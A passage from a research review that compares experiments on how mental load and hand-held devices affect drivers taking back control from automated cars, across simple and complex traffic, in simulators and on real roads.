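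Drivers in Choi and colleagues' experiment had to steer around a vehicle. According to Goodridge and colleagues' summary, harder n-back tasks did not consistently change when drivers responded, but each step up in difficulty added 0.3 seconds between the first turn of the wheel and the moment the car crossed into the next lane. Measuring only takeover time would have missed this delay. Goodridge and colleagues interpret it as a sign that drivers were less ready to carry out the manoeuvre, but it could also come from weaker steering, like that in the two drift experiments.

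The evidence on steering is mixed. Wu and colleagues (2019), also summarised by Goodridge and colleagues, found that load affected neither when drivers began to steer around a vehicle nor how steadily they steered just after changing lane. They did not find the problem that Choi and colleagues reported, but their two measures might not capture a slow crossing.

### Takeovers with time to spare

Mental load might have an effect that is hidden in emergencies but appears when drivers have more time to take over. In *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, Wang, Shi and colleagues gave 42 drivers of a simulated Level 3 car ten seconds to take over. The drivers then had to leave the motorway, avoid an accident or slow down for fog. Before the takeover, they did an n-back task, counted backwards aloud from 3,000 in threes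 or fives, worked out a direction from a spoken description of a route, or did nothing.

Drivers who rated their mental load higher took longer to take over. For each additional point on the 21-point scale, takeover time rose by 0.07 seconds more with the counting task, which required arithmetic, than with the n-back, which required remembering digits. This suggests that a single score for mental load leaves out something relevant to takeover time.

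Wang and colleagues compared drivers' ratings of their mental load, though, rather than easy and hard versions of each task. Drivers gave those ratings after the takeover, so a difficult takeover may have led them to report a higher load. Some of the delay may also have been deliberate, since nobody had to hurry.

After taking over, drivers who reported more load drove slightly slower, by 0.21 m/s per point. Their lateral acceleration was also lower, although a note to one of the paper's tables labels the same variable as longitudinal. Load had no significant effect on how they turned the wheel or how far they strayed from the middle of the lane. Slower driving may be a sensible way to compensate for being distracted, so it doesn't necessarily mean the takeover was worse.

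Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers' State and Task Performance*, also studied planned takeovers, with a ten-second countdown. On a simulated motorway, the car's position in its lane took 13 seconds to settle after a 0-back, 17 after a 1-back and 22 after a 2-back. The position also varied about 4 centimetres more after the 2-back than after the 0-back.

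Each of the three times is a single estimate from the averaged data of 38 people, with no margin of error, so the apparent steady increase with load may not be reliable. Melnicuk and colleagues also excluded the first ten seconds from the calculation, so the 0-back figure depends on what happened just after that cut-off. Drivers answered the n-back task aloud, but they had to read the digits from a phone mounted on the windscreen, with a beep for each one. The screen was the same at every level of difficulty, so it should not explain the differences between levels, but the experiment can't show how drivers would have done with their eyes on the road throughout.

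### How hands-free the tasks were

The experiments differ in more than their results.

| Experiment | How drivers received the task | How they answered | After the takeover | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodridge and colleagues | by ear | aloud | task over | brake |
| Louw and colleagues | by ear | aloud | task over | brake |
| Wilkie and colleagues | by ear | button on the wheel | task continued | steer |
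| Mole and colleagues | by ear | thumb buttons on the wheel | task continued | steer |
| Wang and colleagues | by ear, but not specified for the n-back | aloud when counting | not specified | steer or slow down |
| Melnicuk and colleagues | on a screen | aloud | task over | stay in lane |

None of these tasks required drivers to hold anything. In the two drift experiments, drivers kept their hands loosely on the wheel, so they could press the buttons without reaching. Mole and colleagues had them answer with their thumbs and take over with their fingers to keep the two actions separate. Even so, preparing to press a button may slightly slow a driver's pull on a paddle with the same hand, and spoken answers would have ruled this out.

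A bigger difficulty is that drivers continued the task after the takeover in the experiments that found clear effects on steering, but had already stopped it in those that found no reliable effect on braking. Load may impair steering more than braking, as the cognitive control hypothesis would allow if correcting a machine's mistake takes deliberate effort. Or a task may do harm mainly while the driver is still doing it, whatever the manoeuvre. A braking experiment and a steering experiment would distinguish these explanations if each ended the task at the takeover request for only half of the drivers.

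Some n-back studies that found harm provide little evidence about the effect of mental load alone. Du, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time*, found worse takeovers under high load, but Goodridge and colleagues point out that the n-back in that study also required substantial use of the eyes and hands.

### Is a memory task like a phone call?

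People rarely recite digits while driving, but researchers use such tasks because they can give everyone the same difficulty and easily check whether drivers are really doing them. They often assume that the load is similar to that of a conversation. In *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation*, for example, drivers counted backwards in twos from 3,645 for 20 minutes. The researchers chose this task because it is continuous, like talking on the phone or to a passenger.

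Goodridge and colleagues are less sure, citing Strayer and colleagues (2015), who found clear differences in mental load between a laboratory memory task and everyday activities such as listening to the radio or talking on a hands-free phone. Strayer and colleagues studied manual driving and used a different memory task, so their results can't be used to tell which level of the n-back, if any, matches a call. Goodridge and colleagues suggest comparing several levels with real activities to find out.

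A 2-back is probably harder than a chat about dinner. If it is harder than most calls, drivers who can brake on time after two minutes of continuous memory work should be able to do so after an ordinary call, and the steering results would exaggerate the danger of such a call.

But a call differs from a 2-back in more than difficulty. In Goodridge and colleagues' experiment, the digits stopped when the automated driving ended, whereas a caller may ask a question just as the driver needs to check a mirror. The driver may well answer, since most of Wandtner's drivers without a lockout kept repeating sentences aloud during the takeover. Bad news from a caller may also stay on the driver's mind after the call, which is less likely with a string of digits.

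The pace differs too, because an n-back demands attention every few seconds, while a conversation has pauses in which a driver can look around and catch up with the traffic. A call might therefore do less harm than a 2-back before the takeover request and more harm after it. A fair comparison would require an experiment in which drivers talk to a real person who cannot see the road and nobody ends the call for them.

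## Mental load and device use in simple and complex traffic

No experiment has shown that mental load becomes more important than physical demand as traffic gets more complex, though several have tested parts of this idea. Three of them timed drivers' first action with and without other traffic. The traffic changed takeover times by about the same amount whichever task drivers had been doing. But these experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect, and none compared a held device with a mounted one in both kinds of traffic, so the reversal that the parallel model predicts remains possible.

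### What would support the claim

Mental load overtakes device use only if it causes the shorter delay in simple traffic and the longer delay in complex traffic. In the invented example used earlier to explain the parallel model, putting down a phone delayed the driver by 1.0 second in simple traffic and 0.3 seconds in complex traffic, while mental load caused delays of 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. A full test has to measure both delays in both kinds of traffic.

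Most experiments measure two of them at best. A researcher might find that drivers take over later in heavy traffic and also take over later under mental load. Both would be true if load added the same 0.3 seconds on every road. To support the claim, an experiment has to find an interaction:

extra delay = (delay from load in complex traffic) − (delay from load in simple traffic)

Even if mental load delays drivers more in traffic than on an empty road, a held phone may still delay them more than load does in both conditions. This would be true if, for example, load added 0.1 seconds on an empty road and 0.4 seconds in traffic, while a held phone added 0.5 seconds in each.

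### Searching a screen or remembering digits

Radlmayr and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of task. Of their 48 drivers, 16 did the Surrogate Reference Task while the car drove itself, 16 did a 2-back while the car drove itself, and 16 did the 2-back while driving manually. Every driver came upon four accidents at 120 km/h, each with seven seconds' warning. At one accident, cars filled the lanes on both sides, while at the other three the road was empty apart from the two crashed cars. The two automated groups differed clearly on a separate test of mental load, as expected if the 2-back takes more thought than the Surrogate Reference Task.

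| Accident | First action, search | First action, 2-back | Time to collision, search | Time to collision, 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle lane, dense traffic | 2.71 s | 2.92 s | 1.40 s | 1.50 s |
| Middle lane, empty road | 2.21 s | 2.41 s | 2.64 s | 3.35 s |
| Right lane, empty road | 2.39 s | 1.93 s | 1.80 s | 3.08 s |
| Left lane, empty road | 2.16 s | 2.24 s | 3.02 s | 2.84 s |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison, because the accident was in the middle lane both times and only the traffic differed. In both, drivers with the 2-back acted about 0.2 seconds later than drivers with the search task. The extra delay for the 2-back in traffic, relative to the search task, was therefore

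(2.92 − 2.71) − (2.41 − 2.21) = 0.01 seconds

Traffic delayed the search group by 0.50 seconds and the 2-back group by 0.51. Even the manual drivers, who had nothing to take over, acted 0.45 seconds later in traffic. If all three empty-road accidents are averaged, traffic delayed the 2-back group by 0.27 seconds more than the search group. This would support the claim better, but most of the difference comes from the accident in the right lane, where the search group was unusually slow. With about 15 drivers in each group, either estimate of the difference could be far from the true value.

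The collisions suggest that mental load is not the greater danger in complex traffic, since the 2-back group crashed less often than the search group. In dense traffic, 8 of the 16 drivers with the search task crashed, compared with 3 of the 16 with the 2-back and 4 of the 16 manual drivers. The three accident scenes on empty roads led to only four more collisions in total. Radlmayr and colleagues report a significantly higher collision rate for the search group than for the others. However, for the two automated groups in dense traffic, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven.

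The times to collision seem to show the two tasks becoming equally harmful in traffic, because the gap between them shrinks from 0.71 seconds to 0.10. But these averages leave out drivers who crashed, and the search group lost more drivers that way. Counting each collision as zero brings the dense-traffic averages down to roughly

2-back: 13 × 1.50 ÷ 16 = 1.2 seconds

search: 8 × 1.40 ÷ 16 = 0.7 seconds

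The gap is then about half a second, not much smaller than on the empty road. In dense traffic, both groups braked equally hard, with average peaks of 8.2 m/s².

This experiment doesn't support the claim, but it isn't a strong test of it. The search task mainly occupied drivers' eyes and gave them nothing to put down, so the experiment compares mental load with a visual task more than with holding a device.

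The dense traffic was also complex in an unusual way, because it gave drivers fewer responses to choose from than the empty road did. With cars on both sides, they could at first only brake. They still rated the situation as more complex, at about 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.1 for the others. But if braking for an obstacle straight ahead is largely automatic, as the cognitive control hypothesis proposes, mental load should do little harm there, even though the situation was dangerous.

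### The same tasks with more practice

A later experiment seems to suggest that complexity does change which task is worse. *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, a doctoral thesis (Gold, 2016), describes how 24 drivers took over after four tasks: the search task, the 2-back, a text with blanks to fill in and a mainly manual task. No other traffic was near them. The planned time budget was seven seconds, but a software error made the speedometer show 120 km/h when the car was doing 107, which stretched the budget to 7.8 seconds.

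Here drivers performed worse after the physical tasks. Among the four tasks, drivers acted soonest after the 2-back and latest after the manual task. The minimum time to collision was also longest after the 2-back. After the search task, drivers acted later and came closer to the obstacle than after the 2-back. The differences were small, though, and the measures did not all agree, since drivers also steered most gently after the manual task. They found takeovers most stressful after the text task, yet they did not perform worse.

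Together, the two experiments could be read as support for the claim. The memory task did less harm than the search task on an empty road, but the two led to similar takeover times in an experiment that included dense traffic. The effect of mental load would then get closer to that of the search task as traffic became more complex.

However, three of the four accidents in the experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues also happened on an empty road, with almost the same time budget. They found no significant difference in takeover time between the tasks there either, so traffic complexity can't explain why the two sets of empty-road results differ.

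Practice might explain it. The 24 drivers had avoided 12 broken-down cars in manual driving before the tasks began and took over 12 more times during the tasks, whereas the earlier drivers met only four accidents after a short test drive. Each of the 24 also did all four tasks, which makes small differences between tasks easier to detect.

### Finding a gap while talking

The claim is about judging and choosing, so a better test would give drivers a way out they have to find. Gold describes such an experiment with 72 drivers. Körber and colleagues later used the same drivers for an article on age, so that article is not a second test. The automated car was travelling at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway when a stopped vehicle appeared 233 metres ahead in its lane. The neighbouring lanes held no vehicles, 10 per kilometre (100 metres apart) or 20 per kilometre (50 metres apart). The driver's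 car was always level with the middle of a gap when the takeover request sounded, so the driver could change lanes after checking first.

Half of the drivers played 20 Questions aloud with the experimenter during the automated drive, and the other half had no task. Each driver experienced all three traffic levels once.

| Vehicles per kilometre | First action | Smallest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
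| 0 | 2.57 s | 2.77 s |
| 10 | 3.42 s | 1.72 s |
| 20 | 3.51 s | 1.59 s |

Traffic delayed drivers' first action by almost a second but did not change how soon they put their hands on the wheel. The parallel model predicts this result if traffic lengthens the decision but does not affect the movement. Increasing traffic from 10 to 20 vehicles per kilometre made no significant difference on any measure, so the presence of other vehicles seems to have mattered more than their number.

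Drivers playing 20 Questions did not lose more time in traffic than the others, although they should have if mental load hampers decisions. The interaction between the game and the traffic had an F value of 0.024 for takeover time, whereas chance alone would typically give a value around 1. The researchers found no interaction for hands on the wheel, braking, steering or time to collision either. The game may have brought drivers slightly closer to the stopped vehicle, but that effect was significant only in the less strict of two analyses, and it did not depend on traffic.

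The experiment could still have missed a sizeable interaction. Traffic of 20 vehicles per kilometre delayed drivers by 0.95 seconds, with a standard error of about 0.17 seconds. To test the interaction, one has to compare this delay between two halves of the sample, which doubles the standard error:

2 × 0.17 = 0.35 seconds (before rounding)

A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The estimate here is near zero, so the true extra delay could be anything from about −0.7 to 0.7 seconds. The extra delay in the invented example was 0.7 seconds, so this experiment only just fails to rule out a reversal that large, and it would probably not have detected a smaller one.

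The game was also a moderate mental load. Gold gave it 3 points for mental demand, compared with 9 for the 2-back. It occupied drivers, since those without a task spread their gaze more than 50 per cent wider from side to side than those playing it. But a harder conversation might have had a larger effect.

These averages exclude one takeover, in which a 79-year-old driver did not react to the request while the experimenter was answering the driver's question. The experimenter had to step in after five seconds. Poor hearing may have been the cause, although the driver reported no hearing problems. One case can't establish a risk, but missing the alarm altogether during a conversation is the failure one would most want to know about.

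### Looking up later without acting later

In *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density*, Du, Kim and colleagues (2020) did find an interaction between mental load and traffic, but only in how soon drivers looked at the road. They had 80 students take over eight times each, with four or seven seconds to do so. Before each takeover, the students watched pictures on a mounted tablet and pressed one of two buttons to show whether each matched an earlier one. Half of the trials used a 1-back task and half a 2-back task. Both kept the eyes and a hand busy, so only the memory work differed.

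In most experiments, heavy traffic also blocks the driver's escape routes. Du and colleagues separated the two by putting all other vehicles in the oncoming lanes, either 15 per kilometre or none, and always leaving the driver a free lane. The following averages combine the two time budgets.

| | 1-back | 2-back | Effect of the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road, no traffic | 1.10 s | 1.20 s | 0.10 s later |
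| First look at the road, oncoming traffic | 0.92 s | 1.32 s | 0.40 s later |
| First action, no traffic | 2.32 s | 2.34 s | 0.02 s later |
| First action, oncoming traffic | 2.16 s | 2.26 s | 0.10 s later |
| Smallest time to collision, no traffic | 2.36 s | 2.33 s | 0.03 s shorter |
| Smallest time to collision, oncoming traffic | 1.99 s | 1.97 s | 0.02 s shorter |

The harder task delayed the first look by 0.30 seconds more in traffic than without traffic, a significant difference. But drivers made up most of that time before they acted. The extra delay in their first action was only 0.08 seconds and not significant, and the time to collision hardly changed.

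Du and colleagues suggest that drivers with the easier task had enough spare attention to monitor the road when it was busy, so they looked up sooner. Drivers doing the 2-back could not adapt this way. Mental load could plausibly matter more in complex traffic for this reason, but the effect may depend on the task being on a tablet. A driver doing a spoken 2-back can watch the road throughout, so the same load might not delay the first look.

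High mental load affected drivers' first look and lowered their own ratings of how ready they were by about 7 points out of 100. It had no significant effect on takeover time, peak acceleration, lane position or time to collision, so the paper's summary goes further than the results when it describes worse performance under high load. The ratings fell more without traffic (10 points) than with it (4 points), but that difference was not significant.

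The oncoming cars may also have mattered little to the decisions drivers had to make. In half of the events, the driver only needed to stay in lane, for example past a construction site or round a bend without lane markings. In the other half, a free lane was available regardless of oncoming traffic. An interaction in takeover time might appear if drivers had to judge whether an approaching car left enough room.

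### Pedestrians, crashed cars and city streets

Researchers can also make a situation more complex by changing the emergency. Azimi and colleagues tested whether mental load does more harm when a pedestrian walks into the road and stops there than when a crashed car stands in the left lane. Their 38 drivers faced each hazard after a spoken 2-back, after an ordinary conversation and with no task.

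With no task, drivers needed about 15 seconds from their first action to deal with the pedestrian, but only about 9 seconds for the crashed car. Neither task changed these durations significantly, and neither task's effect differed significantly between the two hazards. The best estimate is that the 2-back added 0.4 seconds more with the crashed car than with the pedestrian, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The 95 per cent range runs from 3.0 seconds less to 3.8 seconds more, so the experiment could not have detected an effect of the size at issue here. The durations also leave out the takeover time, because they start at the driver's first action.

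Azimi and colleagues tested 14 interactions between task and hazard across seven driving measures, and four were significant. Two of the four concerned the total speed drivers lost through braking.

| Before the takeover | Speed lost, pedestrian | Speed lost, crashed car |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 21.0 m/s | 17.8 m/s |
| Conversation | 22.3 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| 2-back | 22.7 m/s | 12.0 m/s |

The tasks had a larger effect on slowing in the simpler emergency. Drivers who had been talking or remembering digits slowed about 30 per cent less for the crashed car, but the tasks hardly changed how much drivers slowed for the pedestrian. It is unclear whether slowing less was worse. A driver might brake little after seeing the crashed car early and moving over smoothly, or because they hadn't noticed the danger.

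The other two significant results are that, after a conversation, drivers' speed and braking were steadier at the crashed car than at the pedestrian. The direction of this difference agrees with the original hypothesis. But conversation had no significant effect on steadiness at the pedestrian, and at the crashed car, drivers were steadier after talking than after no task. Azimi and colleagues think the pedestrian made everyone's driving so variable that it masked the effects of the tasks.

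The tasks also may not have imposed the intended load. Drivers rated the trials with the 2-back as less mentally demanding than those with no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car may be demanding in itself, or that drivers may have neglected the memory task to watch the road. In either case, the no-task trials were not a low-load baseline. The two hazards also differed in movement, predictability, urgency and the time available, so it is unclear which of these differences made the pedestrian the harder hazard.

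*Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared takeovers in a simulated city with takeovers on a motorway. The 18 drivers listened to music, watched videos, or read the news and summarised it aloud. Only 12 or 13 drivers had usable data for each comparison.

| Comparison of takeover times | Standardised difference |
|---|---|
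| City slower than motorway | 0.68 |
| News slower than music | 0.50 |
| Video slower than music | 0.33 |
| News slower than video | 0.09 |

Each figure is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual drivers' differences. With 12 drivers, a figure has to exceed about 0.64 to be statistically significant, and only the effect of the city does. There is almost no difference between the news and video tasks, which are the most useful comparison for mental load because both keep the eyes on a screen but summarising the news takes more thought.

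On the motorway, takeover times were shortest with music, longer with video and longest with news. In the city, they were longest with video and slightly shorter with news. If mental load mattered more in complex surroundings, the gap between summarising the news and the other tasks should have been widest in the city. Liu and colleagues conclude that demanding tasks are a particular burden in complex environments, but they report no test of the interaction between task and environment, and the takeover times do not fit that conclusion. Their heart-rate measurements fit it better, with signs of greater stress during the news task in the city.

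City driving was also slower than motorway driving. In interviews, drivers said city streets were more complex but thought a mistake on the motorway could have worse consequences. A driver may act sooner on a motorway because the danger is greater, even if the decision is no easier.

### When the situation outweighs the task

The situation may matter so much that neither kind of task makes much difference. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, cutting the time budget from seven seconds to four shortened the smallest time to collision by 1.6 seconds, and oncoming traffic shortened it by 0.4 seconds. The harder memory task shortened it by 0.03 seconds. Part of the time budget's effect is unavoidable, because a driver with a shorter budget starts closer to the obstacle, but the effect is still much larger than that of the memory task.

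Radlmayr's doctoral thesis, *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2020), reached a similar conclusion. He varied how long the car had been driving itself in one experiment and what the driver had been doing in another. The non-driving tasks measurably changed drivers' state but not how well they took over. The situation had a strong effect in both experiments. When he pooled the data, he also found that drivers differed a great deal in how soon they took over and how they braked, whatever the circumstances.

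The models that Gold and colleagues built from 753 takeovers seem to show the same thing on a larger scale, since traffic density mattered much more in them than the driver's task. But a weakness is that, in the thesis where he developed such models, Gold scored each task for both manual and mental load and then gave it a single number for use in the models.

| Task | Manual score | Mental score | Number in the models |
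|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No task | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Surrogate Reference Task | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2-back | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Text with blanks | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Manual task | 9 | 3 | 5 |

The last column measures neither physical demand nor mental load. Driving without a task ranks above 20 Questions because drivers with no task did worse, and the 2-back ranks between two tasks that need the hands. Gold checked the order using takeovers on empty roads. If mental load became more important than physical demand in traffic, the tasks would need a different order there, which a single fixed order can't represent. The small effect of this scale is therefore weak evidence about either demand on its own, and weaker still about whether their importance changes with traffic.

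The claim about mental load could be true even if the situation affects takeovers more than the task does. The measured effect of the situation depends on which situations researchers compare. Radlmayr and colleagues used about 30 vehicles per kilometre, a density that Gold considers likely only in traffic jams or at lower speeds. Comparing that density with an empty road will make almost any task look unimportant. Drivers also can't control the traffic when the takeover request sounds, but they can decide beforehand whether to hold a phone or start an argument on a hands-free call.

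Collision counts are also hard to compare between simple and complex traffic, because hardly anyone crashes on an empty road. Suppose a task doubles the odds of a crash everywhere. If 1 driver in 100 would have crashed on an empty road, the task raises that to about 2. If 20 in 100 would have crashed in dense traffic, it raises that to about 33. The task adds about 1 crash in the first case and 13 in the second, although it doubles the odds in both. Any harmful task, mental or physical, would therefore seem to matter more in traffic. Researchers who rely on collisions have to show that the increase from simple to complex traffic is steeper for mental load than for a held device.

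### An experiment that could show a reversal

A decisive experiment would separately vary three things: whether drivers are holding something, how hard they are thinking, and whether the traffic requires a choice. Drivers could do a spoken 0-back or 2-back task, each with and without a phone in the hand. Because they would hear the digits, they could hold the phone without having to look at it. Each driver would do all four combinations in both simple and complex traffic, for a total of eight takeovers.

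Zeeb and colleagues came close to this in 2017, but their two emergencies differed in the manoeuvre, not in how much traffic drivers had to consider. A new study could keep the manoeuvre the same by always placing the obstacle in the middle lane, with too little room to stop. In the simple version, both neighbouring lanes would be empty. In the complex version, a faster car would approach in one of them, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so drivers would have to check which lane was free before steering. Drivers would have the same time budget in both versions.

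The most important comparison is between drivers doing a 2-back with empty hands and drivers doing a 0-back with a phone. If the claim is right, the drivers with the phone should be slower to take over in simple traffic, and those doing the 2-back should be slower in complex traffic. If takeover times vary as much as they did in the experiment with 72 drivers, researchers would need about 135 drivers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-second shift between the two kinds of traffic. That is more drivers than in any of the experiments described here, but it is feasible.

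Comparing collision rates would require many more drivers, nearly 700 in each group to tell a crash rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent. Researchers could instead compare the smallest time to collision, as long as they counted crashes as zero rather than dropping them. They would also have to vary the order of the eight takeovers and analyse each driver's first one separately, because drivers improve with practice and most people on the road will have had little practice at taking over.

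Recording when drivers' hands reach the wheel separately from when they first steer would test both the parallel model and the claim. If the model is right, holding the phone should delay the hands equally in simple and complex traffic but delay steering less in complex traffic.

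## Takeovers on real roads

Holding something delays drivers about as much on real roads as in simulators, at least when the takeover is not urgent. Road studies provide much less evidence about mental load, because researchers can't stage emergencies in traffic and can't tell from video what a driver is thinking.

### A hidden driver in place of the automation

Much of the road evidence comes from Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which the car only appears to drive itself. The participant sits in the usual driver's seat while a hidden second driver drives the car.

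*Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) describes one such car, a Volkswagen with extra steering controls in the rear for a hidden driver. A tinted window lets the hidden driver see forwards but stops the participant from seeing back. The participant presses a button on the steering wheel to switch on the "automation", and the hidden driver takes control. After sending a takeover request, the hidden driver keeps driving until the participant presses the button again. None of the 36 participants guessed that there was a second driver.

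Participants in a car with a hidden driver feel real motion and believe they have to take over a real vehicle. But the hidden driver keeps the car safe however long they take, so a slow response usually has no consequences. Researchers also can't put a crashed car in the lane on a public road. The method therefore mostly shows how people take over when they have no reason to hurry.

### Magazines and mounted screens on the motorway

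Naujoks and colleagues (2019) used a hidden driver to study non-critical takeovers on German motorways after different tasks. Drivers switched off the automation by pulling levers on the steering wheel, and their average times ranged from 2.77 to 5.50 seconds, according to Shi and Bengler.

In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues give times that they credit to Marberger and colleagues, measured for individual tasks during hidden-driver trips on real roads. Drivers playing Tetris on a mounted touchscreen took 3.5 seconds on average to switch off the automation. Those reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds. Those feeling for a particular shape in a closed bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds, mostly because they first had to turn round. These may be some of the same trips that Naujoks and colleagues reported, so the two sets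 of times should not count as independent evidence.

The times are close to what simulator studies would suggest. For a takeover that isn't urgent, the mixed model by Zhang and colleagues predicts 3.4 seconds after looking at a mounted screen and 4.3 seconds after looking at a held one. If the driver must take other road users into account, the predictions rise to 4.1 and 5.2 seconds. The road averages for Tetris and the magazine fall within these two ranges.

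Jarosch and colleagues attribute the 1.5-second difference between drivers playing Tetris and drivers reading a magazine to what the drivers were holding, assuming that the two tasks were about equally mentally demanding. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, drivers who are reading may finish a paragraph before taking over if they have time.

Marberger and colleagues also compared Tetris with an audiobook. The Tetris players first looked at the road about 2 seconds later on average, but they did not touch the wheel or switch off the automation significantly later. Looking away from the road therefore seems to add little delay to a relaxed takeover if the driver's hands are free. Someone listening to an audiobook may already be looking at the road when the request comes, which would explain much of the 2-second difference.

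### A laptop, a tablet and a balloon car

On a test track, where researchers can add a hazard, Shi and Bengler's participants followed another car through a simulated traffic jam at up to 60 km/h. For about 15 minutes at a time, they watched a documentary on a laptop, read a text and typed a summary on the same laptop, or played Tetris on a tablet. The takeover request came when the car ahead sped up, as if the jam were clearing.

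| Task | Device | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | tablet | 5.66 s |
| Documentary | laptop | 6.76 s |
| Reading and typing a summary | laptop | 6.84 s |

Takeovers were significantly faster after Tetris than after the other two tasks. Shi and Bengler had predicted this because Tetris is similar to driving. Shi adds in her doctoral thesis, *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation* (2024), that multiple resource theory would predict the opposite.

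However, the tasks also differed in what drivers had to put away. A tablet is usually easier to set down than an open laptop, and this alone could explain a difference of about a second. Testing the similarity explanation would have required using the same device for all three tasks.

The two laptop tasks make a fairer comparison for mental load. Summarising a text takes more thought than watching a film, and it also involves typing, but the average times differed by only 0.08 seconds. This agrees with the simulator evidence that harder thinking adds little when the driver already has a device to deal with. But only 26 drivers had times for all three tasks, and the standard deviation of individual times was about 2.6 seconds, so the experiment could easily have missed a delay of half a second.

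On the last drive, the car ahead swerved left, revealing a stationary balloon car in the lane. Participants had received the takeover request about 175 metres before the balloon car, which gave them at least ten seconds at 60 km/h. Most steered round it, but one would have hit it if the hidden driver hadn't intervened. The time to collision did not differ significantly between the tasks, though only 24 drivers had usable data and each task had a different group of drivers.

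The videos show problems that takeover times don't measure. One participant, a 27-year-old student, was typing on a laptop when the takeover request came. It was dark and raining. The student put the laptop in a box on the passenger seat, took the wheel and switched off the automation after 6.21 seconds, close to the average. But the driver's seat was too far back for the student to reach the accelerator. The student pulled the seat forward with one hand while steering round the balloon car with the other, and never checked a mirror.

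Among the 28 drivers whose videos were clear enough to analyse, 13 at least once did something such as move the seat after taking over, switch off the interior light while driving in the dark, or change lanes without looking at the next lane. Some of this behaviour comes from drivers getting comfortable during automated driving, whatever their task, and would not show up in a simulator with a fixed seat.

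These takeover times are long compared with those of Naujoks and colleagues, and eight of the 94 recorded takeovers took more than ten seconds. The laptop, the lack of urgency and the darkness in which half of the participants drove are more likely reasons than the track itself. Shi and Bengler cite hidden-driver results by Klamroth and colleagues, with averages of 3.62 seconds on a track and 3.58 seconds in real traffic. Drivers in the dark took 0.9 to 1.9 seconds longer than those in daylight, although this difference was just short of statistical significance.

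### When no alarm sounds

DEKRA's *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022) describes a track experiment on a more dangerous kind of takeover. DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company, and TU Dresden tested 36 people in a prototype that actually drove itself, at up to 50 km/h on a route it had already driven. A safety driver rode along to brake if necessary, and an experimenter in the back triggered faults with a button.

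Some participants only monitored the car, while others did a visual task on a tablet fixed in the vehicle. The car gave no warning of three of the faults: driving over the line at a stop sign, drifting towards the opposite lane, and swerving to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there. A takeover counted as successful if the driver made the right manoeuvre before a collision could have happened.

Depending on the fault, 58 to 89 per cent of the drivers with the tablet task failed, compared with 24 to 61 per cent of those who were only monitoring. DEKRA says failures were about twice as common with the tablet in every scenario. That can't be quite right for the stop line, where over 60 per cent failed even without a task, because twice that would be more than 100 per cent. When the car sounded a false alarm instead, everyone in both groups took over.

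Nobody had to put anything down, so holding a device can't explain the extra failures. Drivers looking at the tablet probably didn't see the fault in time, but the task may also have occupied their minds, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It does show that a mounted screen can be a serious problem when the car sounds no alarm, even if it seems fairly harmless when there is one. But the false alarm was an easier test, because drivers had no hazard to deal with after taking control.

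### Takeovers in ordinary driving

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest collection of everyday takeovers in this report, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. Most of these takeovers were routine, such as switching off the system to turn or change lanes. After watching the videos, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 clips in which the driver continued in lane or behind another car.

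These drivers usually decided when to take over, so there is often no takeover request from which to measure a takeover time. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

The danger continued after drivers took control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Measurements that stop at the driver's first action would miss this period.

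Wang and Zhou also fitted an equation in which drivers brake in proportion to looming, defined as closing speed divided by distance. Given the actual motion of the car ahead, it predicted the gap between the cars over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.3 metres. This fits the idea that braking for a looming car is automatic, but they built the proportionality into the equation, and a standard alternative was about as accurate.

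The clips contain video of the road and signals from the car, but no video of the driver, so they can't show whether a driver who braked late was holding a phone, deep in conversation or watching the road. They also leave out drivers who should have taken over but never did.

### How often drivers turn to other tasks

Other researchers have filmed or observed drivers while the car helps with the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled 41 studies comparing Level 2 automation with manual driving in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Drivers looked away from the road more under Level 2, with a standardised difference of 0.51, but their mental load hardly differed.

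Drivers also did more visual and manual tasks under Level 2, but this result came mainly from simulators. The difference was 0.76 in three simulator samples and only 0.11 in seven road samples (95 per cent range −0.07 to 0.29). People may be more careful when they can really crash. But in most of the road studies, researchers watched the drivers or restricted their phone use, so the small difference may not reflect what people do when alone. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in these results.

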